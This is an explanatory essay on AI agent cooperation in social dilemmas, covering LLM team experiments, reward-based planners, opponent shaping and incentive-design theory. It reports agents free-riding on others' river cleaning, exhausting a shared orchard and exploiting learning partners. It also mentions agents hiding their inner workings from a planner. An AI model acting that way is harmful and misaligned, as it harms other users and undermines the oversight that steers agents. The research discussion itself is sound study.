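In one world, apples grew only while somebody cleaned a river, and cleaning took time away from picking. Teams of copies of a single model shared the cleaning at first, but over the trials it fell to fewer agents in nearly every team. In teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, this was a sensible division of labour, since total cleaning stayed high. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes that it planned to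 rely on the others' cleaning and concentrate on picking.

The other world was an orchard where apples regrew faster if other apples remained nearby. Every team stripped it bare in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5's team took the longest to do so because its agents worked out that they should wait for regrowth. From the third trial on, almost all of these agents concluded that waiting wasn't worthwhile, because the others took the apples anyway.

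This is close to what premise 2 predicts, but Guo and colleagues sampled only three configurations of each world. Their agents also could not make agreements, whereas real agents often will be able to.

A second experiment from late 2026 suggests that fear can reduce cooperation without any increase in greed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams, rewarding every agent for the team's result. They tested versions saved during training on games the model hadn't been trained on. In an eight-player Stag Hunt that needed six hunters, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents' written reasoning didn't become more selfish, but it mentioned the safety of the guaranteed hare more often.

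Zarov and colleagues rewarded agents for a common result, but this didn't make them cooperate in every setting. Contributions to a public good peaked at 81% midway through training, fell to 31%, and ended at about half. When players could punish each other, however, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. Agents sharing a fishery also kept close to its stated sustainable quota and never exhausted it. The team reward may not have caused the decline in contributions, since the researchers trained no comparison model on individual rewards.

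Ordinary training after a model's initial text-prediction stage can also make it less cooperative. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models before and after this training, in games of 200 rounds. In a public goods game, the share of each contributed point returned to the giver was lowered from 0.8 to 0.4. Before the training, the models' contribution rate barely changed in response, falling from 60% to 57%. These rates are close enough to 50% that they may reflect random choice rather than a preference for cooperating. After the training, the rate fell from 42% to 31%. The trained models cooperated less, but they also responded more to the payoffs, as a planner needs them to.

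### Making the agents themselves cooperative

The main alternative to a planner is to build agents that cooperate on their own. The simplest way is to prompt them to. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish personas, and found that it could play in line with them to some extent. Newer models follow such prompts much more closely. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated 0.6% of the time when both players had aggressive prompts, and all the time when both had cooperative ones.

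Developers can also build cooperation into the training reward, most simply by rewarding each agent with the sum of both players' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that sum rises by 2 whenever one player switches from defecting to cooperating, so the learner's rate of change becomes +2 instead of −1. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models on explicit moral rewards, some for acting rightly and some for good consequences. An agent that had learned a selfish strategy could unlearn it, and some moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

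Cooperative behavior learned in games is harder to transfer to settings that are less like games. *Pedagogical Games* reports that moral training on numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated environments, but only when the training used repeated public goods games and matched their complexity to the model's ability. Training on two-player games of reciprocity didn't transfer. Prosocial dispositions may also not be enough for a group to keep cooperating. In *Social Priors* (2026), groups of five agents with prosocial training sustained a shared lake until the twelfth month in only 6 of 15 runs.

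An agent that simply maximises the sum has another weakness. Its rate of change is +2 even when the other player always defects, so it goes on cooperating and its user gets 0 every round. Piche and colleagues' answer is to train agents in reciprocity, with a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Ordinary policy gradient strengthens actions with a high advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage, for agent 1 at round *t*, with

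$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

The second term multiplies the partner's advantage by how well agent 1 has done lately. γ reduces the weight of older rounds, and β sets the weight of the whole term. Suppose agent 1 loses a point by cooperating, its partner gains 3, and βγ is 1. If agent 1's recent total is +1, the sum is −1 + 3 = 2, and training makes cooperation more likely. If the recent total is −1, the sum is −1 − 3 = −4, and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent learns to help a partner that has treated it well and to stop helping one that hasn't.

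In all three of Piche and colleagues' games, agents trained this way earned more together than greedy agents, and greedy learners couldn't exploit them. A finished agent even led a learning opponent towards cooperation by making cooperation rewarding, as a planner would from outside the game. Training requires access to both players' rewards, but the finished agent doesn't need it.

### Pressure to earn more

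A common objection is that cooperation depends on developers and users choosing it. Getting developers to choose it may be easier than it sounds, because a few companies make most of the leading models, and Affonso's results suggest that training largely determines how cooperative those models are. Getting users to choose it is harder, and Pal and colleagues undid the cooperation of three leading models with one sentence. The same tools can also make models more or less cooperative. For example, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes one fine-tuning recipe that can make GPT-4o either self-interested or moral.

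Users will want whichever agent earns them more, and in two-player dealings that may well be the cooperative one. Suppose pairs of agents meet for ten rounds, using the payoffs at the start. A reciprocator cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Two reciprocators get 30 each. A defector gets 13 against a reciprocator, which gets 9, and two defectors get 10 each. If a fraction *x* of the agents are reciprocators, being one pays better when

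$$30x + 9(1-x) > 13x + 10(1-x)$$

which holds once *x* exceeds 1/18. A small minority of reciprocators can therefore hold its own, and competition between vendors would help it grow. For this kind of dealing, the case for a planner is weak.

In larger groups, however, an agent that stops cooperating punishes everyone, including those who cooperated. Guo and colleagues put one Claude Opus 5.5 agent in a team with four other models. In the river game, Claude noticed that another agent never cleaned, but kept cleaning. The team did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most. A user comparing the agents' earnings would have dropped Claude. In the orchard game, Claude gave up cooperating and concluded in its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

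Alice's job-application agent is in the same position. It might be willing to hold back as long as other applicants' agents do, but it can't see which of them are flooding employers. If it retaliates by sending a thousand applications, it harms recruiters and careful applicants as well as the culprits.

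## A planner that anticipates how agents will learn

Premise 3 is that an outside party can get agents to learn to cooperate, at a bearable cost. Baumann and colleagues tested the first part in 2018, on learners simple enough to describe with one number each. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), existing remedies for gradient learners that drift into mutual defection modify the learner, for example by making it give weight to the group's payoff. Baumann and colleagues instead changed only the learners' rewards.

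### Why ordinary reinforcement learning fails the planner

The players learn by trial and error, but this method fails for a planner that tries various payments and repeats those followed by high welfare, because a payment doesn't change welfare in the round when it is made. Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents have both just defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Welfare for the round is 2. It remains 2 whether the planner pays each agent 3, fines each agent 3, or does nothing, because the agents have already acted and the planner's payments don't count towards welfare.

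Ordinary policy gradient compares the rewards that follow different actions. Here welfare is the same after every payment, so on average the planner's updates don't favor one payment over another.

A payment has a delayed effect, slightly changing the probability that each agent cooperates next time. A planner could wait and compare welfare over many later rounds, and *The Good Shepherd* (2022) describes a planner trained on how its actions affect the learning of others. Instead of waiting, the planner designed by Baumann and colleagues predicts each agent's next update and evaluates a payment by the welfare that would follow.

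### Deriving the planner's rule

Each learner *i* has an adjustable number, θ, which sets its behavior. The planner, *p*, has its own adjustable numbers, which set the rewards it gives after each outcome. The symbol ∇ is a slope, or how fast a quantity rises as one of these numbers rises. V is expected welfare.

A learner's total expected reward is what it gets from the game plus what it gets from the planner:

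$$V_i^{\text{tot}} = V_i + V_i^{p}$$

The learner moves its number in the direction that raises this total. Its step size, η, determines how far:

$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta_i\left(\nabla_i V_i + \nabla_i V_i^{p}\right)$$

The first slope in the brackets comes from the game, and in a social dilemma it may point towards defection. The planner can change only the second slope.

Instead of present welfare, the planner tries to raise welfare after all the learners have taken this step. With θ now standing for all their numbers together, this is

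$$V(\theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Payments now matter, because they affect every Δθ.

If the steps are small, each one changes welfare by roughly its own length times the slope of welfare in that learner's number. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$V(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx V(\theta) + \sum_i \Delta\theta_i\,\nabla_i V$$

The planner then works out how this forecast changes with its own numbers. Present welfare doesn't depend on them, and neither does the slope that comes from the game, so both drop out:

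$$\nabla_p V(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx \sum_i \eta_i\,\left(\nabla_p\nabla_i V_i^{p}\right)\left(\nabla_i V\right)$$

For each learner, the first bracket measures how strongly a change in payments would alter the learner's next step, and the second measures how much that step would affect welfare. The planner adjusts its numbers in proportion to the sum over all learners. It has no reason to pay a learner whose behavior doesn't affect welfare, even if a payment would easily change that behavior.

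### One step by hand

Let *b* be the gap between what the planner pays an agent for cooperating and what it pays for defecting. A reward of 2 for cooperating gives *b* = 2, and so does a fine of 2 for defecting. Without a planner, Alice's expected reward has a slope of −1 in *p*, her agent's probability of cooperating. The planner's payments change this slope to *b* − 1. The agent therefore stops learning when *b* is 1 and learns to cooperate when *b* is larger.

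Suppose both agents start by cooperating a quarter of the time and have a step size of 1, which keeps the changes visible. As in the repair-shop example, θ sets *p* through the logistic curve, so the slope in θ is the slope in *p* times *p*(1 − *p*) = 3/16. If Bob's agent cooperates with probability *q*, welfare is 2 + 2*p* + 2*q*, which is 3 at the start.

| Gap *b* | Slope in *p* | Change in θ | Cooperation after the step | Welfare after the step |
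|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.19 | 21.7% | 2.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25.0% | 3.00 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.19 | 28.7% | 3.15 |

The planner's rule gives nearly the same answer without trying each gap. Raising *b* by 1 moves each agent's θ by 3/16, and the slope of welfare with respect to each θ is 2 × 3/16. Multiplying these and summing over both agents gives a welfare gain of about 0.14 per unit of *b*.

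This gain is positive even when *b* is 0. A tiny payment can't reverse the agents' learning, but it slows their drift towards defection, which counts as an improvement for the planner. The planner can therefore reach a payment above 1 by small increases instead of having to find one by chance.

However, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) appears twice in the planner's gradient, once for how far the agent moves and once for how much welfare changes in response. When both agents cooperate only 1% of the time, the gradient is about 360 times smaller than at 25%. A planner introduced after the agents have settled into defection therefore has only a very weak gradient to learn from. Baumann and colleagues' agents started at 25%, so their experiments don't test this case.

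### The same look-ahead in a player's hands

The idea of differentiating through someone else's next update comes from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, usually shortened to LOLA. There, the one looking ahead is a player. It assumes that its rival will take one ordinary gradient step, and it adjusts its own play partly for the effect on that step. Researchers call this opponent shaping. With step sizes δ for the player and η for its rival, player 1's update is

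$$\delta\,\nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_2 V_1\right)\left(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2\right)$$

The first term is ordinary learning. The second term multiplies how much the rival's step affects player 1's reward by how much player 1 can alter that step. Baumann and colleagues' rule has the same form as the second term, with social welfare in place of player 1's reward. It has no counterpart to the first term because the planner's payments do not immediately affect welfare.

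The planner can also influence others more directly, by rewarding their actions. A player can shape its rival only by how it plays, which achieves nothing in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Bob's reward has a slope of −1 in his own agent's cooperation whatever Alice's agent does, so LOLA's second term is zero. Foerster and colleagues' players meet repeatedly and remember the last round, so one player can reward the other's cooperation by cooperating in return. A planner's rewards can influence even an agent with no memory.

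In Foerster and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.99 each. Two LOLA players averaged −1.04 each, usually by learning tit-for-tat. When a LOLA player met an ordinary learner, the LOLA player got −1.28 and the ordinary learner got −1.54, so both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other.

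LOLA players cooperate only when it benefits them, and Baumann and colleagues note that shaping a rival's learning for one's own advantage doesn't always promote cooperation. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes a game in which two LOLA players each press ahead, expecting the other to give way, and both end up worse off.

Later shapers exploit ordinary learners much more thoroughly. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two ordinary learners each got a payoff of 1 per round. When one of them was a shaper, it got 3.96 and the other got 0.10. In a similar experiment in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the ordinary learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper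 in 16.4%. An agent can thus learn to cooperate to its user's great disadvantage, so a high cooperation rate for one agent doesn't show that steering has gone well.

Two shapers may do better together. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained two agents against each other, starting from policies that had learned to extort a partner. Each agent's attempt to extort the other pushed both towards cooperation. Two copies of Lee and colleagues' shaper also cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds.

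An outside planner can still be useful when a shaper has a social goal. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed their shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, the other learner's reward rose to 2.86. They also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, which is the planner's measure of welfare, but the game then had an equilibrium in which the shaper cooperated while the other player defected. With the usual payoffs, this gives the defector 4 and the shaper 0, while mutual cooperation gives a total of 6. A planner outside the game can aim to maximize the sum without any player having to give up its own payoff.

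### Results in the three games

In their main experiments, Baumann and colleagues used two learners with one parameter each and a planner whose single-layer neural network set the payments. Each run lasted 4,000 episodes of one round each. The planner could give or take at most 3 per player per round, and its objective included a small penalty for payments. The results are averages over ten runs.

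Every game had R = 3 and P = 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma had the payoffs used above. Chicken had T = 3.5 and S = 2, and the Stag Hunt had T = 2 and S = 0, so both differ slightly from the standard versions.

The limit on payments was loose. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires a gap of just over 1 between the payments for cooperating and defecting, and a planner that rewards cooperation with 3 and fines defection 3 creates a gap of 6. The experiments therefore show that the planner can find payments that work when it has plenty to spend. Judging how cheaply it can do this requires looking at the amounts it actually paid.

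| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation 4,000 episodes after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Welfare without the planner | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| Welfare with the planner | 5.98 | 5.995 | 5.96 |
| Welfare 4,000 episodes after switching it off | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |

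For these learners, the first half of premise 3 clearly holds. With the planner on, the rate of mutual cooperation varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between runs, and welfare in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt almost tripled.

In Chicken, the planner improved welfare less than one might expect from the cooperation rates. When one player defects and the other cooperates, they get 3.5 and 2, a total of 5.5. Without the planner, the learners mostly settled on this outcome, so welfare was already 5.44 out of a possible 6. The planner raised the total by about a tenth, and its larger effect was to divide it equally between the players.

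In the Stag Hunt, the planner had less to do than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It only had to raise both agents' rate of cooperation from a quarter of the time to more than half, because beyond that point the game itself rewarded cooperation. For the same reason, cooperation survived after the planner was gone, while agents in the other two games could gain by defecting again.

The Prisoner's Dilemma results suggest that withdrawing the planner suddenly can leave one agent exploited by the other. After the planner left, welfare was 2.60, which implies that agents cooperated 15% of the time on average. Mutual cooperation was only 0.48%, so if both agents in every run had returned to defection at the same pace, that average would have been at most about 7%. In at least some runs, then, one agent must still have been cooperating fairly often while its partner defected.

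### From rewards to penalties

The planner changed its method during training without being instructed to. At first it rewarded cooperation, and both greed and fear soon fell below zero. Once the agents nearly always cooperated, it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on punishing defection.

This saves money because the agents' learning depends only on the gap *b*, while the planner's spending depends on how often it has to pay. Fines count as a cost in the planner's objective, just as rewards do. With a gap of 2 and an agent that cooperates a quarter of the time, rewarding cooperation costs an average of 0.50 per round, while fining defection costs 1.50. When the agent cooperates 99% of the time, rewards cost 1.98 and fines cost 0.02. The cheaper method is the one that applies to the rarer action, so the planner should switch from rewards to fines when cooperation passes one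 half. As defection became rare, the amount the planner gave or took per round fell towards zero.

The switch works on these agents because they don't anticipate it. The planner rewards cooperation while it is rare and stops when it becomes common, so an agent that anticipated this could collect more reward by staying uncooperative for longer. A LOLA player looks ahead in this way and could try to shape the planner.

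### Only moving money between players

A planner without a budget could be revenue-neutral, taking from one player exactly what it gives to the other. Baumann and colleagues tested this, and a variant in which the planner had to estimate expected rewards from sampled play. The table shows mutual cooperation, then average incentives per round. The incentives must be totals for both players, because two entries exceed the limit of 3 for a single player. Fines must also be added to rewards, not subtracted, because the revenue-neutral payments would otherwise sum to zero.

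| Planner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 98.7%, paying 0.77 | 99.0%, paying 0.41 | 99.1%, paying 0.45 |
| Exact values, revenue-neutral | 91.4%, paying 0.61 | 98.9%, paying 0.31 | 69.2%, paying 0.19 |
| Estimated values | 61.3%, paying 3.31 | 52.2%, paying 2.65 | 96.0%, paying 4.89 |

The revenue-neutral planner did almost as well as the unrestricted one in Chicken, somewhat worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and much worse in the Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt average combines two very different results. The standard deviation was 45.3 percentage points, which is what ten runs would produce if seven reached about 99% and three stayed near zero.

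Baumann and colleagues suggest that a planner in the Stag Hunt does best by making mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less attractive, which it can't do by redistributing payoffs. In Chicken, the planner mainly has to prevent one player from exploiting the other, which it can easily do with a transfer between them.

Some algebra suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the planner moves an amount *x* from the defector to the cooperator whenever the agents choose differently. By defecting, Alice's agent loses *x* if Bob's agent cooperates and misses out on *x* if Bob's agent defects. Either way, the transfer makes defecting worse by *x* relative to cooperating, so a transfer slightly above 1 is enough to make cooperation the better choice in all three games. Redistribution could have worked in every run, so the failures probably have something to do with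 how the planner learned.

The planner may sometimes have acted too late. Welfare in this Stag Hunt is 2 + 4*pq*, so one agent's cooperation adds little when the other rarely cooperates. As both agents drift towards defection, the planner's gradient shrinks, which can leave a planner that starts slowly unable to reverse the drift. In Chicken, agents that begin at a 25% cooperation rate initially move towards cooperation on their own, which gives the planner more time. Starting the Stag Hunt agents at different cooperation rates would test this explanation, but Baumann and colleagues report results only for 25%.

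### Ten players

Baumann and colleagues also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0, and payoffs between these extremes change linearly with the number of cooperators. The agents learned to cooperate with high probability when the planner was present and to defect when it was absent. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the method scales easily to more players.

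This test is easy because the payoffs are linear in the number of cooperators, and the planner was in effect solving the two-player problem for ten agents at once. With *k* cooperators among the other nine players, an agent gets *k*/3 by cooperating and 1 + *k*/3 by defecting, so defecting always gains it exactly 1. When one agent switches to cooperating, it loses 1 and each of the other nine gains ⅓, so welfare rises by 2. Both figures are the same as in the two-player game.

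Group dilemmas are often not this simple. A fishery may survive until one boat too many goes out, and then collapse. The effect of one agent's cooperation then depends on how many others cooperate. The planner's linear forecast would be least reliable near the point of collapse, where a small change in behavior can cause a large change in welfare.

### How much the planner had to know

In the main experiments, the planner could calculate the exact expected rewards and had access to each learner's internal number and gradient. Without the exact rewards, it had to average over sampled rounds, and its rule multiplies two such averages, each with its own error. Mutual cooperation then fell to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, and differed between runs by about 20 percentage points. It stayed at 96.0% in the Stag Hunt, perhaps because imperfect incentives are good enough when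 mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium.

Even the estimating planner could see the number inside each learner that determines how often it cooperates. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have reason to hide their inner workings. They propose inferring this number from an agent's actions, but leave testing this to future work. The inference would be easy for their own learners, because an agent that cooperates in 30 of 100 rounds probably has a cooperation rate of about 30%.

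Anticipating how an agent will learn is harder when the agent is a neural network. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the Coin Game, in which two players, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins. Each player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's color. If players took coins indiscriminately, half the coins they collected would be their own color. For LOLA players, the share was about 80% when they could read each other's networks and about 60% when they had to infer them, so with inference they achieved only about a third of the improvement over indiscriminate play.

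Later work suggests that a planner may not need this access. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that a planner can reach the social optimum by following only the slope of the social cost, without knowing the agents' private costs or how they learn. The proof assumes that every incentive produces exactly one equilibrium, so it doesn't cover games like the Stag Hunt. Lee and colleagues' shaper also works without reading its opponent's parameters, although they first trained it against simulated learners whose policies they could observe.

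Seeing an agent's internals helps the planner only if it also knows how the agent learns. The planner's rule assumes that agents learn by plain gradient ascent, and Weis and colleagues criticise similar assumptions in opponent shaping as rigid. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that LOLA considers only immediate effects on its opponent's learning. The planner has the same limitation because it looks only one update ahead, so it would reject a payment that lowers welfare at the next step but raises it later.

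The learners had no memory, so they also couldn't return a favor or retaliate. They had only two actions, one of which was defined as defection. The planner observed every choice and never had to determine whether it was defection. If a job-application agent sent 40 applications in a day, a planner would first have to determine whether that counted as defecting. The results were mixed when Baumann later tried the method on neural-network learners in the Coin Game.

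The experiments also leave the second half of premise 3 in doubt. With exact values, the payments were small compared with the gains in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. With estimated values, the planner gave or took an average of 4.89 per round in the Stag Hunt, although moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation adds only 4 to welfare. The average was 3.31 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the possible gain was also 4 but cooperation was much lower. In Chicken, the average was 2.65, almost five times the 0.56 that full cooperation would have added to what the agents achieved without a planner.

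## What incentives cost, and whether cooperation outlasts them

Some of Baumann and colleagues' planners gave or took more per round than cooperation was worth. But they were still learning, so we can't infer from their spending the least a better-informed planner would need to spend. Three quantities matter here. The promised payment is the most the planner commits to hand over in a round, the actual payment is what it does hand over, and the standing payment is what it must keep handing over each round once everyone cooperates.

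The promised, actual and standing payments can differ widely. In a Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, a planner might promise a payment of 2 to anyone who hunts the stag alone. Hunting the stag then yields more than not hunting it, whether the partner hunts it (4 against 3) or not (2 against 1), so both agents learn to cooperate. If each agent starts by cooperating a quarter of the time, exactly one of them hunts the stag in ⅜ of rounds, so the actual payment averages 0.75 at first. It peaks at 1, when both cooperate half the time. Once both always cooperate, nobody hunts alone and the standing payment is zero.

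### The price of one outcome

In *K-Implementation*, which first appeared in 2004, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) work out the least an outsider must pay to bring about a chosen outcome using only promises of payment. The outsider can add payments of zero or more, but can't change the rules, forbid actions or take money from anyone. It has to see what the players do, and they have to believe that it will pay. The players need only avoid dominated strategies, meaning those for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. A set of promises is a *k*-implementation if players who avoid dominated strategies can reach only desired outcomes, and the outsider pays at most *k* when those outcomes occur.

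For a single target outcome *z*, the lowest possible cost is

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{a}\, g_i(a)$$

Here *g* is what player *i* would gain by switching to strategy *a* while everyone else sticks to the target. The formula adds up each player's largest such gain, or zero if no switch helps. The cost is therefore zero exactly when the target is already a Nash equilibrium.

When the target is mutual cooperation, each player's gain from switching is its greed. The Stag Hunt therefore costs nothing, while the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 costs 1 for each player, or 2 per round. Fear doesn't appear in the formula. The planner still has to promise a lone cooperator enough to cover it, but pays that amount only if somebody defects.

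Large promises can also be free. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and both suffer if they choose the same one. The outsider promises the first agent 10 if both pick the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both pick the slow one. The first agent then does best on the fast provider whatever the other does, and the second does best on the slow one. They choose different providers, so the outsider pays nothing. This works only on agents that can read and believe a promise, since others would have to be paid a few times before they responded to it.

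In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner must keep paying 2 per round, because if it stops, each agent again gains 1 by defecting. The payments raise welfare from 2 to 6, so they may be worthwhile, but the planner needs enough income to cover them.

### Fines cost less but need more power

A fine of 1.5 on each defection also makes cooperation the better choice, but nobody pays it once all players cooperate, which is why Baumann and colleagues' planner moved from rewards to fines. Monderer and Tennenholtz exclude fines because many interested parties have no authority to impose them. Unlike a bonus, which a player can ignore, a fine requires someone able to collect it from a player that would rather leave.

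Fines also make detection harder because they give agents a reason to hide defection, whereas bonuses give them a reason to prove cooperation. Mistaken fines hurt cooperators too. If a platform catches 60% of defections but wrongly flags 10% of cooperators, defecting raises the chance of a fine by only 50 percentage points. The fine must then exceed 2 to outweigh a gain of 1 from defecting, and at that level each cooperator loses about 0.2 per round to false accusations. These losses may lead users to leave the platform even though its planner spends nothing on incentives.

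### Steering learners through their regret

Learners don't drop a bad strategy at once, and a planner may not know how they learn. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume only that each player's regret stays within a known limit. Regret is how much more a player would have earned over *T* rounds by sticking to its best single action, given what the others did:

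$$\text{Reg}(T)=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t(a_t)$$

Here *v* is the player's reward including the planner's payments, and *a*ₜ is the action it chose in round *t*. Suppose Alice's agent hunts hares for 100 rounds while Bob's hunts the stag. Alice's agent earns 300 instead of the 400 it would have earned by hunting the stag, so its regret is 100. If Bob's agent also hunts hares, Alice's has zero regret, because hunting the stag alone would have earned it nothing.

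A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round tends to zero. Many standard algorithms keep total regret after *T* rounds to around √*T*, so the average falls from about 0.1 after 100 rounds to 0.01 after 10,000. In a stag hunt, two such learners can still keep hunting hares forever. Zhang and colleagues' planner is given the payoffs and the limit on regret, but no other information about how the players learn. It is designed to bring them to a chosen equilibrium while the average payment it actually makes tends to zero.

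No fixed total budget *B* can guarantee that the players settle on a good equilibrium. The proof constructs two players in a game with a good and a bad equilibrium and payoffs between 0 and 1, and limits their regret after *T* rounds to 2√*T*. For the first *B*² rounds, they play an equilibrium of whatever game the planner's offers create, which causes no regret while the limit grows to 2*B*. From then on, they play the bad equilibrium unless the offers make it unstable. To make it unstable, the planner must offer enough for the players to collect more than ½ in that round, and they choose actions that collect it. The budget runs out before this has happened 2*B* times, and each time adds at most 1 to their regret. The players therefore stay within the limit and return to the bad equilibrium permanently.

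Players this stubborn are a worst case. Baumann and colleagues' Stag Hunt learners needed only a finite amount of incentive. The proof limits what a planner can guarantee when it knows only the regret bound, and has little bearing on cases where the planner understands how a learner behaves.

A total that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is enough. Zhang and colleagues' planner pays each player a small bonus α for choosing its part of the target, plus 1 whenever another player has deviated. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the extra 1 covers anything the player could lose through the others' behavior. The target action is then better by at least α in every round, so each deviation adds at least α to a player's regret. If average regret is about ε, deviations can occur in at most about ε/α of rounds, and the average payment is at most about

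$$\alpha+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

A small α keeps the bonus small but lets deviations continue for longer. Choosing α = √ε balances these two effects. If total regret grows like √*T*, the average payment per round falls like *T*<sup>−1/4</sup>, while the total grows like *T*<sup>3/4</sup>. Playing 10,000 times as many rounds therefore cuts the average by a factor of 10 but multiplies the total by 1,000.

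With two players whose regret stays within √*T*, the theorem guarantees an average payment below a tenth of the payoff range only after about 10 million rounds. That would take about four days for agents that contact a service 30 times a second, but about 27,000 years for agents that negotiate once a day. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to tighten the constants, so steering may be much faster in practice.

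Promised payments become the harder problem in games with several moves, because the planner may see only the moves that players actually make, and the situation in which a reward would change their minds may seldom arise. A reward in a rare situation has to be large to influence players' choices. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on payments per round is enough for every such game. Their solution lets the promised payment grow like *T*<sup>1/8</sup> while the average actual payment falls like *T*<sup>−1/8</sup>, so players must trust growing promises from a planner that rarely pays.

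*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that a planner that doesn't know the players' payoffs can use payments to learn them. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) combines this with steering. Its average payments fall roughly as *T*<sup>−1/8</sup> over *T* rounds, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 million times as many rounds. It also assumes that agents keep separate track of what they learn in each context the planner creates, which is a strong assumption about agents the planner didn't build.

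Cooperation in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma still requires payments. If each agent's bonus fades below 1, defecting earns more, and a no-regret learner will learn to defect. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result for an investment game in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*. When the planner picks a target that needn't be an equilibrium, fading payments can fail even if the planner also controls what the players know, and it may have to pay a constant amount per round.

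### Sharing rewards instead of paying for them

Players can avoid needing outside money by agreeing beforehand to share their rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider binding agreements in which each player keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. They look for the largest *s* at which cooperation is still dominant, meaning best whatever the others do.

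In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, Alice's agent gains 1 by defecting and costs Bob's agent 3. After sharing, Alice's agent keeps *s* of its gain but also bears 1 − *s* of the other's loss. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$s\le 3(1-s)$$

so each agent can keep up to ¾ of its reward. In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the defection that tempts an agent costs the other only 2, and the limit is ⅔. When both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each hands over 0.75 and receives 0.75, so each still ends up with 3.

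Players in larger groups have to share more of their rewards. In Baumann and colleagues' ten-player game, a cooperator gives up 1 and the other nine gain 3 between them. With *n* players and the same totals, each player can keep at most 3/(*n* + 2) of its own reward if cooperation is to be worthwhile, which is a quarter for ten players and about 3% for a hundred. Each of the others gains too little from one agent's cooperation to offer much for it. But if each player's choice affects only one neighbor, players can keep far more. Each gives a quarter of its reward to the one player whose choice affects it and keeps three quarters, regardless of group size.

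Job applications resemble the expensive case, because sending many of them harms every other applicant a little. A more basic problem is that players need a reward they can transfer and value equally, and Alice can't give 97% of a job to the other applicants. Even where transfers are possible, some players will refuse to sign the agreement. In Chicken, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate anyway can get 4 by defecting, but only 3 under the agreement.

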